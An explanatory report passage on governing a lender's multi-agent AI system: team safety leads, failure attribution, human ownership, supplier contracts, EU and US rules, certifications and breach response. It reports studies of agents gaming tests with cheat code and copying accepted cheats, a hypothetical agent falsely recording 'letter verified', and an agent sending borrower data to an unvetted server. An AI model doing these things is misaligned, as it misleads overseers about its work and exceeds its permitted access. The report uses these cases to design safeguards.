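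- **Review** made each module wait for approval from a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager. It did not help reliably, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.
- **Shared responsibility** told every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, or told coders to report concerns to the manager. Neither version closed the gap.
- **A safety lead** was one coder with the job of making the finished program safe and the power to change any module. This raised the average score by 26 points.
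- **A safety specification** was a document that the manager wrote and shared before dividing the work. It added 15 points.
- **A lead and a specification together** added 32 points, and only this combination worked reliably across the models.

Chat and review probably failed because each agent still had its own piece to finish. The lead was responsible for the whole program, so it had a reason to run it and the authority to repair it. Testing, discovery and fixing account for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's, which fits this explanation. The document seems to have made each agent's choices more cautious without making anyone check the result.

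The second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, gave weaker support. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap here, at 3 points, although it had the largest on the sepsis task. The other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Diffusion of responsibility explained little of the gap. Adding a lead alone raised scores by 1.5 points, which could be chance, and adding a lead with a specification raised them by 8.5.

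In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests. With Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. The gap was smaller for most of the newer models.

The lender can't copy the safety lead exactly, because an agent that may change anything has far too much authority. The lender could instead add an agent that reads one borrower's conversation, ledger entry, decision and draft letter, and can hold the result but not alter it. In the November case, that agent would have seen both sets of dates. But the study tested a lead that could make repairs, so the lender would need to check whether an agent that can only hold results works as well.

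### How one accepted shortcut spreads

Agents can also learn bad habits from each other's work. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade code written just to satisfy a test, so writing such code was cheating.

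When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs, and software labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

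Catching a cheat did not stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% if it was labelled "accepted". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

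The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, nearly as low as with an empty record. This is a good reason for the lender to start each borrower's case in a new conversation.

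Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest program could pass.

The lender could create the same pressure by accident. Suppose its hardship form requires an employer's letter, which a self-employed borrower can't provide. One agent enters "letter verified" to get the form through, and the system marks the case complete. If later agents read completed cases as examples, they may do the same. The lender should therefore let agents learn only from cases that an employee has checked, and give them a way to report that a form doesn't fit the borrower's situation.

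### When agents serve different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each agent served a different user. They tested 77 scenarios across four settings, with up to five models.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. Larger teams did worse, partly because many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

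In a simulated clinic, some patients revealed urgent symptoms over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book these patients in time, at least one agent knew every relevant fact in 80% of cases, so missing information was not always the reason for the failure.

The best remedy depended on the setting. Adding a lead agent helped teams that shared a computing budget. In group food orders and trip bookings, allowing only a lead agent to check out worked about as well as rerunning failed cases. The main problem there was timing. Users' agents nearly always sent the important request to the agent placing the order, but the request reached that agent's working context before checkout in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, which rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

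The lender has a similar timing risk, because its accounts sub-agent could collect a payment while its hardship sub-agent is still reviewing a request to skip it. The program that already holds collections for an employee's approval can prevent this by blocking them while a hardship request is open.

All three studies used simulations. The researchers built in the conflict or the faulty test, and no employee could step in, so the percentages don't predict how often the lender's assistant will fail. The finding that teams often do worse than one agent is more likely to carry over, since it appeared with different tasks, models and scoring methods. However, the same Anthropic fellowship programme supported both studies that compared teams with single agents, so their evidence is not fully independent.

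The gap varied too much for the lender to rely on an existing figure. The lender can measure its own gap by adding cases like the November one to its end-to-end tests and counting how often the assistant catches the conflicting dates, with and without a lead.

### Tracing a failure to one agent and one step

Failure attribution is the task of identifying which agent and which step caused a run to fail. Researchers usually give a language model the record of the run and ask it to name both. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original study on Who&When, a widely used set of failed runs, found the right step in only 25.5% of cases in one part of the set and 8.8% in the other.

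Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several of them on Who&When. In the longer runs, which averaged 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. In the shorter runs, which averaged nine steps, it scored 67% and 51%. There were only 28 long runs and 63 short ones, so the 36% represents ten runs.

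How accurately a failure can be traced to one agent or step depends heavily on what the system recorded. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with complete records, including everything each agent had received. Their best method identified the right agent from these records in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, leaving little more than what each agent had written, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33%.

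Those figures assume that the investigating model is given the correct final answer. Without that answer, the method that only read the complete records found the right step in 26% of cases. An employee should therefore redo a disputed loan decision before anyone uses a model to find what went wrong.

Experts also disagree about what causes a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 289 runs, and the experts disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. When they asked language models several times, the answers included many of the causes that the experts had named. Earlier studies may therefore have found low accuracy partly because they counted only one answer as right.

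Very high scores can mislead too. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a set of failures that other researchers had created by inserting errors. In one group of runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. In another set, a simple word-based classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. A lender that buys an attribution tool should ask how well it performs on natural failures.

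A tool with 82% accuracy would still identify the wrong agent nearly one time in five. It would be good enough to show an engineer where to look first, but too unreliable for charging a supplier or disciplining an employee. Some failures also have no single agent at fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents together can behave in ways that none of them does alone.

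### Assigning responsibility before something fails

Because the cause of a failure is hard to establish afterwards, the lender should decide in advance who must prevent each kind of failure. It can do this in five steps.

**Each outcome should have one named human owner.** The lender's inventory already lists an owner for each component, but a borrower complains about an outcome, such as a refused request. The head of loan servicing could own hardship decisions, including errors that start in parts other teams maintain. Singapore's voluntary guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, advises tying each agent to a human user or department that authorises its actions, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. A named person, with a deputy to cover absences, is safer than a department because responsibility can diffuse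 among colleagues as well as among agents.

**Write a duty for each agent.** The duty should say what the agent must check and when it must stop.

| Agent | Must do | Must stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Pass on every report with its unresolved conditions | Two reports disagree |
| Accounts | Compare the processor's dates with the ledger | The dates differ |
| Hardship | Apply the written rule to the dates and documents supplied | A date or document is missing or impossible |
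| Letters | State the decision exactly as recorded | The draft and the decision differ |
| Safety lead | Check the whole case before the borrower hears the result | Any part conflicts with the ledger or the conversation |

These instructions aren't enough by themselves, because telling every coder to look after safety didn't work in the sepsis study. Ordinary code should enforce a duty wherever it can, for example by comparing the two sets of dates. Each duty also needs an employee who keeps it up to date.

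**Record every hand-off.** A useful record shows what one agent gave another and what authority the recipient had. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a formal version, in which certificates show who delegated what, written clauses state each agent's duties, and investigators use the recorded conduct to trace causes afterwards. The lender can keep a simpler record. This is how one might look for the November refusal:

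| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and case | 2 November 2026, 10:42; hardship request 20617 |
| From and to | Orchestrator to hardship sub-agent |
| Task | Decide whether the borrower may skip the payment due on 15 November |
| Evidence passed on | "Two payments skipped on 20 November 2025" |
| Source of evidence | Payments server, through the accounts sub-agent |
| Unresolved conditions | None |
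| Authority used | Ten-minute permission to read this borrower's file; no permission to change the ledger |
| Model and skill | Provider A's large model; hardship skill, with its version and checksum |
| Result | Refuse: three skips within twelve months |
| Approver | None required |
| Outcome owner | Head of loan servicing |
| Full input | Checksum, with a link to restricted storage |

An investigator could see from this record that the dates came from the processor, that both skips had the same date, and that no employee had to approve a refusal. Attribution is much less accurate without the full input, but the input contains private data. The lender can keep it in storage that few employees can open and delete it after the complaint period ends.

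**Serious decisions need a named approver.** The lender already requires approval before it collects money. It should also require approval for refusals, because a refusal leads to a collection. Reviewing ten refusals a day at five minutes each would take 50 minutes. The approver should see the dates from the ledger next to the sub-agent's summary. The approver is then responsible for judging what was on the screen, and the outcome owner for whether the screen showed enough.

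**The lender should set a rule for conflicts between agents.** For example, the ledger could take precedence over other sources on dates, and a hold from any agent could stop the case. While a case is on hold, the lender doesn't collect the payment or send a refusal, and an employee decides by the end of the next working day. A faulty agent could freeze every case, so staff need an alert when holds rise sharply.

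Some evidence suggests that stated priorities help. In one setting that Paliskara and colleagues tested, four agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. Both reached 97% after the researchers gave them the manager's order of priority and a lead that dropped the last change. The researchers ran this improved version only five times per scenario, but Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order alone.

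### Whether a single owner is only a formality

One objection is that the head of loan servicing can't answer for work that nobody could follow. At 300 requests a day and up to four hand-offs each, the assistant could produce 1,200 records a day, which would take 40 hours to read at two minutes each. The Frontier Model Forum says it is impractical to review such systems one output at a time, and warns that approvals can create an "illusion of oversight" when users just click through them.

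*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves, within a formal model of people and AI agents working together, that once the agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold, not every important outcome has an identifiable party who was involved enough and knew enough to bear responsibility. If the lender's assistant is past that threshold, naming someone as its owner will not make that person meet both conditions.

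Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *What's my role?* (2024) describes how a human operator can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for a system's outputs without having created them or being able to understand them. This could easily happen to the employee who approved the $400 collection, because that person's name is on the transaction even though the approval screen showed only the amount and the account number.

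The best reply is that an owner doesn't have to follow every step. Before the lender had an assistant, the head of loan servicing didn't read every clerk's file either, but set the rules, checked a sample, and stepped in when results were bad. An owner can still do all three. If 5% of hardship decisions are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95^50). The owner can learn that the assistant makes mistakes without reconstructing each agent's reasoning, although one month's sample is too small to measure the error rate precisely.

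The owner can also reduce the agents' autonomy by having code count the skipped payments and an employee handle the unusual cases. This leaves fewer decisions that no person understands, although the theorem still holds and the lender can't easily tell which side of the threshold its assistant is on.

These replies work only if the owner has real power. The head of loan servicing should be able to switch off automatic hardship decisions without asking anyone, require changes from the engineers, and have paid staff time for the monthly sample. Otherwise, the objection is right and the title mainly determines whom to blame. None of the three studies of agent teams tested human ownership. The leads that helped were AI agents, so the case for a human owner rests more on experience with other kinds of work than on experiments.

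A capable owner will still face failures that nobody could reasonably have prevented. In the November case, the processor changed the meaning of a date without notice, and the lender had no reason to expect it. The owner must then refund the $35, find the other borrowers whose dates were wrong, and assign someone to compare the processor's dates with the ledger from now on.

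## Writing contracts and meeting legal duties

Suppose the lender asks the payment processor to cover the borrower's $35. If the processor promised only a working server in their contract, it can reply that the server worked. If it promised 30 days' notice before changing the meaning of any returned value, it broke the contract and the lender has a claim. A $35 claim isn't worth pursuing, but the notice would have given the lender's engineers a month to adapt before any borrower got a wrong refusal.

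### Who has a contract with whom

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it, but borrower data also reaches other companies. The letters vendor keeps names, addresses and decisions on servers it rents from a cloud company. If the cloud company loses that data, the lender can usually claim only against the vendor, which must then claim against the cloud company. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech Sourcing* (2026), a law firm's note on products from several AI vendors, warns that the main contractor often depends on outside models and data sources that it doesn't fully control. It advises buyers to map which vendors process which data, and where.

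The lender has some relationship, direct or indirect, with 15 outside parties. It negotiated with two of them.

| Agreement | Suppliers | What the lender can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated contract | Letters vendor; payment processor | Whatever it obtained in negotiation |
| Standard terms | Provider A; Provider B; storage company; credit bureau; customer-records company; mailbox host | What the published terms promise |
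| Licence only | Open-weight publisher; gateway project; the e-mail server's volunteer; three skill authors | Permission to use the files, usually with no warranty |
| None | The letters vendor's cloud company | Nothing directly |

The six suppliers in the licence-only row don't normally receive borrower data, because their files run on the lender's machines. The danger is bad code or bad instructions, and the lender can't require a volunteer to fix either. It can sometimes pay for an edition that gets fixes sooner, as LiteLLM's does. Otherwise the lender has to rely on its own vetting and pinning, or replace the component.

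The lender would usually cover the cloud company through a flow-down clause, in which the letters vendor promises to impose the lender's conditions on each of its subcontractors and to accept liability for their failures. EU data-protection law already requires this of suppliers that process personal data on a customer's behalf. The clause lets the lender claim against the vendor, but the lender can recover only as much as the vendor is able to pay.

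### The clauses that matter

No survey in this field shows which clauses small customers get, so the last two columns below are estimates based on how much each supplier needs the lender's business.

| Clause | What to ask for | From the letters vendor | From a large model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors | Names, tasks and locations; notice before a change | Likely | A published list; a customer who objects may have to leave |
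| Changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, prompt or data format | Likely | Notice of retirements, rarely of small changes |
| Data use and retention | No training on borrower data; deletion after a fixed period | Likely | No training is usually standard; shorter retention may need approval |
| Incident notice | A fixed number of hours after discovery | Likely | Standard wording only |
| Audit | Recent audit reports, answers to questions, permission to test | Likely, with limits on testing | Reports only |
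| Liability | A higher limit for data breaches | Possible, up to the vendor's insurance | Unlikely |
| Exit | Export of data, proof of deletion, 90 days' help | Likely | Export and deletion, without help |

In the change clause, the lender should list the changes it cares about: a different model, a different host for the same model, new standing instructions, a new tool, and any field whose meaning changes. "Material changes to the service" would probably not have covered the processor's new dates, because the processor saw them as a minor correction. Future of Privacy Forum's *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity* also recommends notice of updates and audit rights. It suggests that contracts give a person a clear way to intervene in every high-impact decision.

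Deadlines for reporting incidents add up along a supply chain. Suppose the cloud company must tell the letters vendor within 72 hours of discovering a breach, and the vendor must tell the lender within 72 hours of hearing about it. Both companies can meet their deadlines and the lender may still not hear for six days. A 24-hour limit at each step would cut that to two days. The period should start when a supplier suspects a breach, because confirming one may take weeks. Some suppliers give late notice even when the contract is clear.

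Liability caps matter most in a large breach. Suppose $60 of the lender's $100 daily spending on models goes to Provider A, whose terms limit its liability to one year's fees. The lender could recover at most $21,900. If Provider A lost data on all 40,000 borrowers and it cost $10 each to notify and help them, that would cover about 5% of the $400,000 bill. The lender can try to buy insurance for the rest, but it is cheaper to send the provider less data, for example by leaving borrowers' names out of account look-ups.

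An audit right is of limited use to a small customer like the lender, which has no staff to inspect a data centre. Permission to test is more useful. NIST, the US standards agency, suggested in its 2024 guidance on generative AI that contracts let customers evaluate a supplier's AI processes, according to the copy at myctrl.tools. The letters vendor could give the lender a test account for running its own cases after every update.

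A small customer's main bargaining power is its ability to leave. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, about five of 18 respondents (28%) said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some customers can leave. The best time to ask for a clause is before signing or renewing, when the vendor could still lose the sale.

### What model providers' standard terms promise

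The big model providers' published terms differ less than their prices. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised not to train models on business customers' content, though OpenAI could do so if the customer agreed. Both generally limited their liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. In its 2025 terms for the Gemini programming interface, Google said it didn't use prompts from the paid service to improve its products, but it reserved the right to use prompts from the free one. An engineer who tested the hardship prompt with real borrowers' letters on a free account would have given up the protection the lender was paying for.

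A promise to delete data also has exceptions. OpenAI normally deleted API data after 30 days, but in May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered it to keep output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had to keep new data until late September. The order did not affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to keep. Such an agreement is worth requesting for borrowers' termination letters, even if the provider has to approve it.

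Notice of changes is the weakest part of these terms. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is enough time for the lender to run its 1,440 test cases on a replacement, but the promise doesn't cover changes to the software around a model that keeps the same name. Providers also revise their terms, so the lender should save a dated copy of the version it accepted and compare it with the current one each quarter.

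### The EU AI Act's rules for the supply chain

If the lender also served borrowers in the EU, the AI Act could apply to its assistant. The Act puts its main duties on the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The lender built most of the assistant itself, so it would be the provider. High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness. A tool that only moved payment dates might fall outside that category, but the hardship sub-agent reads a credit report before deciding. The lender should plan as if the rules apply until a lawyer tells it otherwise.

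Many suppliers of agents' tools fall outside the EU AI Act's main roles, but Article 25(4) covers them through contracts. Under the amended text in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

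Suppliers are exempt if they publish their tools or components for free with an open-source licence, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. The lender would therefore need no agreement with five of its six licence-only suppliers (the gateway project, the volunteer and the three skill authors), provided that their licences qualify. It would need one with the sixth, the publisher of its open-weight fallback, but that publisher probably doesn't know the lender exists. Unless the publisher offers a standard agreement for this purpose, the lender may have to stop using the fallback for hardship decisions.

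A company can also become a provider without building anything. If the lender bought a general chat assistant and used it to assess borrowers' credit, it would change the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one and take over the provider's duties from the seller. Article 25(2) would then oblige the seller to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless the seller had clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The buyer therefore has reason to check the seller's terms for this exclusion before signing.

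These duties have not started yet. The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cobalt, a law firm, lists creditworthiness assessment among these systems. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives December 2027 and August 2028.

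A three-year contract that the lender signs now will still be in force when the rules start, so it should already include the clauses. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists responsibilities that such contracts should divide between the parties, including logging, model updates, support after incidents and help with regulators' assessments. The Act also allows the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms, which would most help small buyers because they have the least power to draft their own. According to a Council of the EU document, guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain are in preparation.

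### Financial rules on suppliers' suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial firms, though some non-bank lenders fall outside it. Firms under DORA must keep a register of all their contracts for computing services and of the subcontractors that effectively support a critical or important function, such as collecting payments. The contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract such a function, and on what conditions.

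More detailed rules on subcontracting followed in July 2025. A supplier must tell the financial firm about a material change in its subcontractors early enough for the firm to assess the risk. The supplier may make the change only if the firm approves or doesn't object within the notice period, and the firm can end the contract if the supplier ignores an objection. European supervisors had also drafted an article on monitoring the whole chain of subcontractors, but the final rules left it out because the European Commission said it went beyond what DORA authorised. A firm must still assess the risks of long chains, so it needs to know who is in them.

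In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on third parties in June 2023. It covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination, and says that using a supplier does not reduce a bank's own responsibility. When a bank can't negotiate the terms it wants, the agencies say it should understand the resulting risk and decide whether the contract is still acceptable. This guidance and the agencies' separate guidance on model risk are both written for banks.

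The lender isn't a bank, but similar duties can apply to it in two ways. A bank that owns the loans may pass its requirements on to the lender in the servicing contract. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule also applies directly to non-bank lenders, which must choose service providers that can protect customer information, require that protection by contract, and reassess the providers periodically. The rule is hard to apply to the volunteer's e-mail server because there is nobody to sign a contract. The lender would have to show that its own controls protect the mailbox.

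### Official guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the NSA and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls the 30-page document the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents. The guidance creates no legal duty by itself, but a court or regulator might later use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

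One part of the document covers third-party components. The NSA summarises the document's general advice as deploying agents in small steps, with explicit accountability and human oversight. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance* reports a stricter recommendation that an organisation keep a registry of trusted third-party components and use only those. The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a risky action goes ahead. This protects the lender less than it appears to, because models often make the same mistakes.

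A separate information sheet from the NSA and its partners covers the whole AI supply chain. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the sheet divides the chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and buyers can use its list of risks to write questions for vendors. The lender could send the letters vendor one question on each of these six parts. Provider A is unlikely to fill in a small customer's questionnaire, so the lender would have to find the answers in Provider A's published documents.

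### When an agent picks a supplier by itself

All these rules work best when a company knows its suppliers before they receive any data. An agent that can search a registry and connect to what it finds can send data to a supplier the company doesn't yet know about. Suppose the letters vendor's sub-agent detects that a borrower's postcode looks wrong. Within a few seconds, it searches a public registry, finds a server that checks addresses, and sends it the borrower's name and address.

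By then the lender's data is with a company that nobody has vetted. Nobody has done the kind of due diligence that US bank regulators advise, and there was no notice period of the kind DORA requires. If the assistant were a high-risk system in the EU, the address server would arguably be a tool "used" in it, so Article 25 of the AI Act would require a written agreement, and none exists. The lender might still have a contract, because most US states have adopted a uniform law that lets electronic agents form one even if no person reviewed what they did. Depending on the facts, the sub-agent could have accepted the server's standard terms, including a right to keep the address, on behalf of the vendor or even the lender.

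An approved list solves this for the agents that the lender runs. Its engineers already limit each sub-agent to two tool servers, and they can add an address checker to the list after a normal review. The list is a greater hindrance to an agent that does open-ended research, because finding unfamiliar tools is part of its value. The lender could let that agent use unlisted tools only for tasks that involve no borrower data, and have it propose unlisted tools for other tasks to an employee.

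The lender's list has no effect inside the vendor's servers, so the contract has to cover them. A useful clause would allow the vendor's agents to send the lender's data only to companies on the agreed subcontractor list, and require the vendor to log every outside server its agents contact. Without such wording, a vendor could argue that it never "appointed" the address company as a subcontractor. The lender can use the log to check whether the vendor kept its promise, but only after the data has left.

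### What certificates show

Buyers who can't audit a supplier often ask for a certificate instead. Three are common for AI products, and they examine different things.

| Certificate | What an auditor examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A company's controls over security and, if it chooses, matters such as availability and privacy | Whether its agents behave safely; often the controls of its subcontractors |
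| ISO 42001 | How the company manages its AI work, including who is responsible for what | Whether a particular agent works |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and technical tests for a particular agent | Agents, tools and versions outside the chosen scope |

Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports. A Type 1 report describes controls on one date, while a Type 2 report tests them over a period, often six or twelve months. Many reports leave out subcontractors' controls, a practice called the carve-out method, and list only what the audited company expects of them. A clean SOC 2 report from the letters vendor could therefore include no test of the cloud company that stores the letters. The lender should look for the section on "subservice organisations" and request those organisations' reports too.

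ISO 42001 covers how a company manages its AI systems. Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 vendor governance* explains that a certified company stays accountable when a third party influences its AI system, and must define roles for model developers, data providers and others involved. These requirements would help the lender find out who at the vendor has to approve a new model, but they would not show whether the new model writes accurate letters.

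AIUC-1 is newer and more specific. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits, which suits products that change often. But AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit will cover. The letters vendor could get certification for a version that only drafts text, then sell the lender one that also sends e-mail.

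AIUC also has a conflict of interest because it writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on insurance if they certified unsafe agents. That does give them a reason to be strict, but only about losses that the policies cover. Wrongly refusing a borrower, for example, may never lead to an insurance claim.

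In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, announced a joint service. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI agents. Together, the assessments cover both the company and the agent, which neither does alone, but how comprehensive the review is still depends on the scope the vendor chose.

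#### Whether AIUC-1 stops at the model provider

Vuksan, whose company sells file inspection, criticises AIUC-1 because its requirement to vet vendors stops at the model provider. The standard's wording supports him. In the January 2026 version, copied in LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, control E006 on vendor due diligence applies to "foundation and upstream model providers". CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes the same limit.

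If the lender sought certification for its whole assistant, E006 would cover only the three models out of the 16 components that outsiders supply. It would not require the lender to vet the letters sub-agent, the gateway, the five outside tool servers (including the volunteer's e-mail server) or the six outside skills.

Other controls in AIUC-1 cover part of the gap. One restricts unsafe tool calls, another requires outside testing of tool calls at least every three months, and E009 requires continuous monitoring of third parties' access to AI systems and data. MCP Shield's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, a vendor's explanation of a later update, says that E009 is now mandatory and links it to tool servers and agents that appear at run time. The criticism is therefore right about due diligence but not about the whole standard. Monitoring might show that the e-mail server had started to contact a new address,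 but only after some letters had been sent there, and it would not make anyone read the server's code before installation.

HITRUST, which runs a security certification programme, has drafted a broader requirement that covers all external commercial providers of AI components. It would cover about ten of the lender's 16 outside components, but the word "commercial" probably excludes the volunteer and the skill authors. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* has auditors check whether earlier assessments included connected third-party models and services, and whether the assessors were independent of the component vendors. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, agrees that dependence on third parties is a risk for financial firms.

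A certificate is most useful for prompting better questions. Before relying on one from the letters vendor, the lender should get the scope statement and check the model versions, tools and data flows it lists against the lender's own inventory. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

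One argument for new rules is that small customers have little bargaining power. The lender can't make Provider A announce small changes to a model, and neither can thousands of other small customers. A law could require providers to notify every customer of these changes, at little extra cost per customer. New rules could also cover suppliers that an agent chooses at run time, when it is too late for the existing duties to vet suppliers and sign contracts with them. The five-country guidance already recommends an approved list, but vendors can ignore that recommendation without breaking the law.

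Opponents can point out that the lender is already responsible for its decisions, whichever tool an agent used, so a borrower who is wrongly refused doesn't need a special law on agents to complain. Detailed rules could also become outdated quickly, given that tool servers couldn't deliver skills to Claude until November 2026. The EU's experience supports some caution, because its July regulation postponed the high-risk rules before most of them had taken effect and said that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

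A law on agents also has to define "agent", even if a certification scheme can leave the word undefined, because companies need to know whether the law applies to them. A broad definition would cover simple scripts that call a model, while a narrow one would encourage vendors to describe their products as something else. New duties on toolmakers might also drive away volunteers. The open-source exemption in Article 25 avoids this by leaving the burden on the company that uses the tool.

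Two narrow duties seem easier to justify than a general law on agents. Legislators could require large model providers to announce changes that affect how a model behaves, and require vendors to give business customers a current list of everyone who receives their data, including servers that an agent selected by itself. Neither duty depends on a definition of "agent", and both would give small customers information they can't obtain by negotiating. The duties would not address the volunteer's e-mail server, but the lender can replace that server without a new law.

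## Responding when a supplier is breached or withdraws

A contract may entitle the lender to notice of a breach within 24 hours, but the lender's staff still have to respond. Suppose the project behind the lender's gateway announces that a recent release contained code that steals keys. Staff need to stop the theft without destroying evidence of what the thief took.

### The response, in order

Staff first find out whether the malicious version ever ran. The inventory shows the version in use now, and old copies show earlier ones. After its March compromise, LiteLLM told users to check their computers, build systems, container images and deployment logs, because another program could have installed the package as a dependency. The lender should assume the malicious version ran unless someone can show that it didn't.

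Staff then disconnect the gateway machine from the network to stop further theft, but leave it switched on because switching it off would erase its memory, which may show what the malware was doing. The agents can no longer reach any model through the gateway, so the website tells borrowers that an employee will reply.

Before anyone cleans the gateway machine, an engineer should copy its disk, memory and logs to storage that the gateway's accounts can't change. The lender should also save the usage records that its model and cloud providers keep, because an intruder who controlled the gateway could have edited its logs.

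Staff should next revoke and replace the credentials. If a thief may already be using the keys, staff should revoke them at once, even though this stops the assistant. If theft is unlikely, they can avoid an interruption by creating a new key, switching programs to it and then revoking the old one. The new keys must go onto a clean machine, or the malware will steal them too. Staff should then try each old key to confirm that the service refuses it. LiteLLM's October breach began with a key that the team had meant to revoke in May.

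While engineers replace keys, loan-servicing staff check what the agents did during the breach. An intruder in the gateway can alter models' replies, so staff compare each payment, ledger change and letter from that period with the borrower's conversation. They also look for lasting changes, such as new gateway keys, new OAuth grants, edited skills and mail-forwarding rules.

Finally, the lender notifies the affected people and organisations, often in stages because the first list is incomplete. After its April breach, Vercel widened its search to include records of network requests and who had read stored variables, and found more affected customers. It also published the identifier of the compromised Context.ai application so other companies could search for it on their own administration pages. In the United States, the Safeguards Rule requires a non-bank lender to notify the Federal Trade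 Commission within 30 days if a breach exposes unencrypted information about 500 or more customers.

### Why removing the component is not enough

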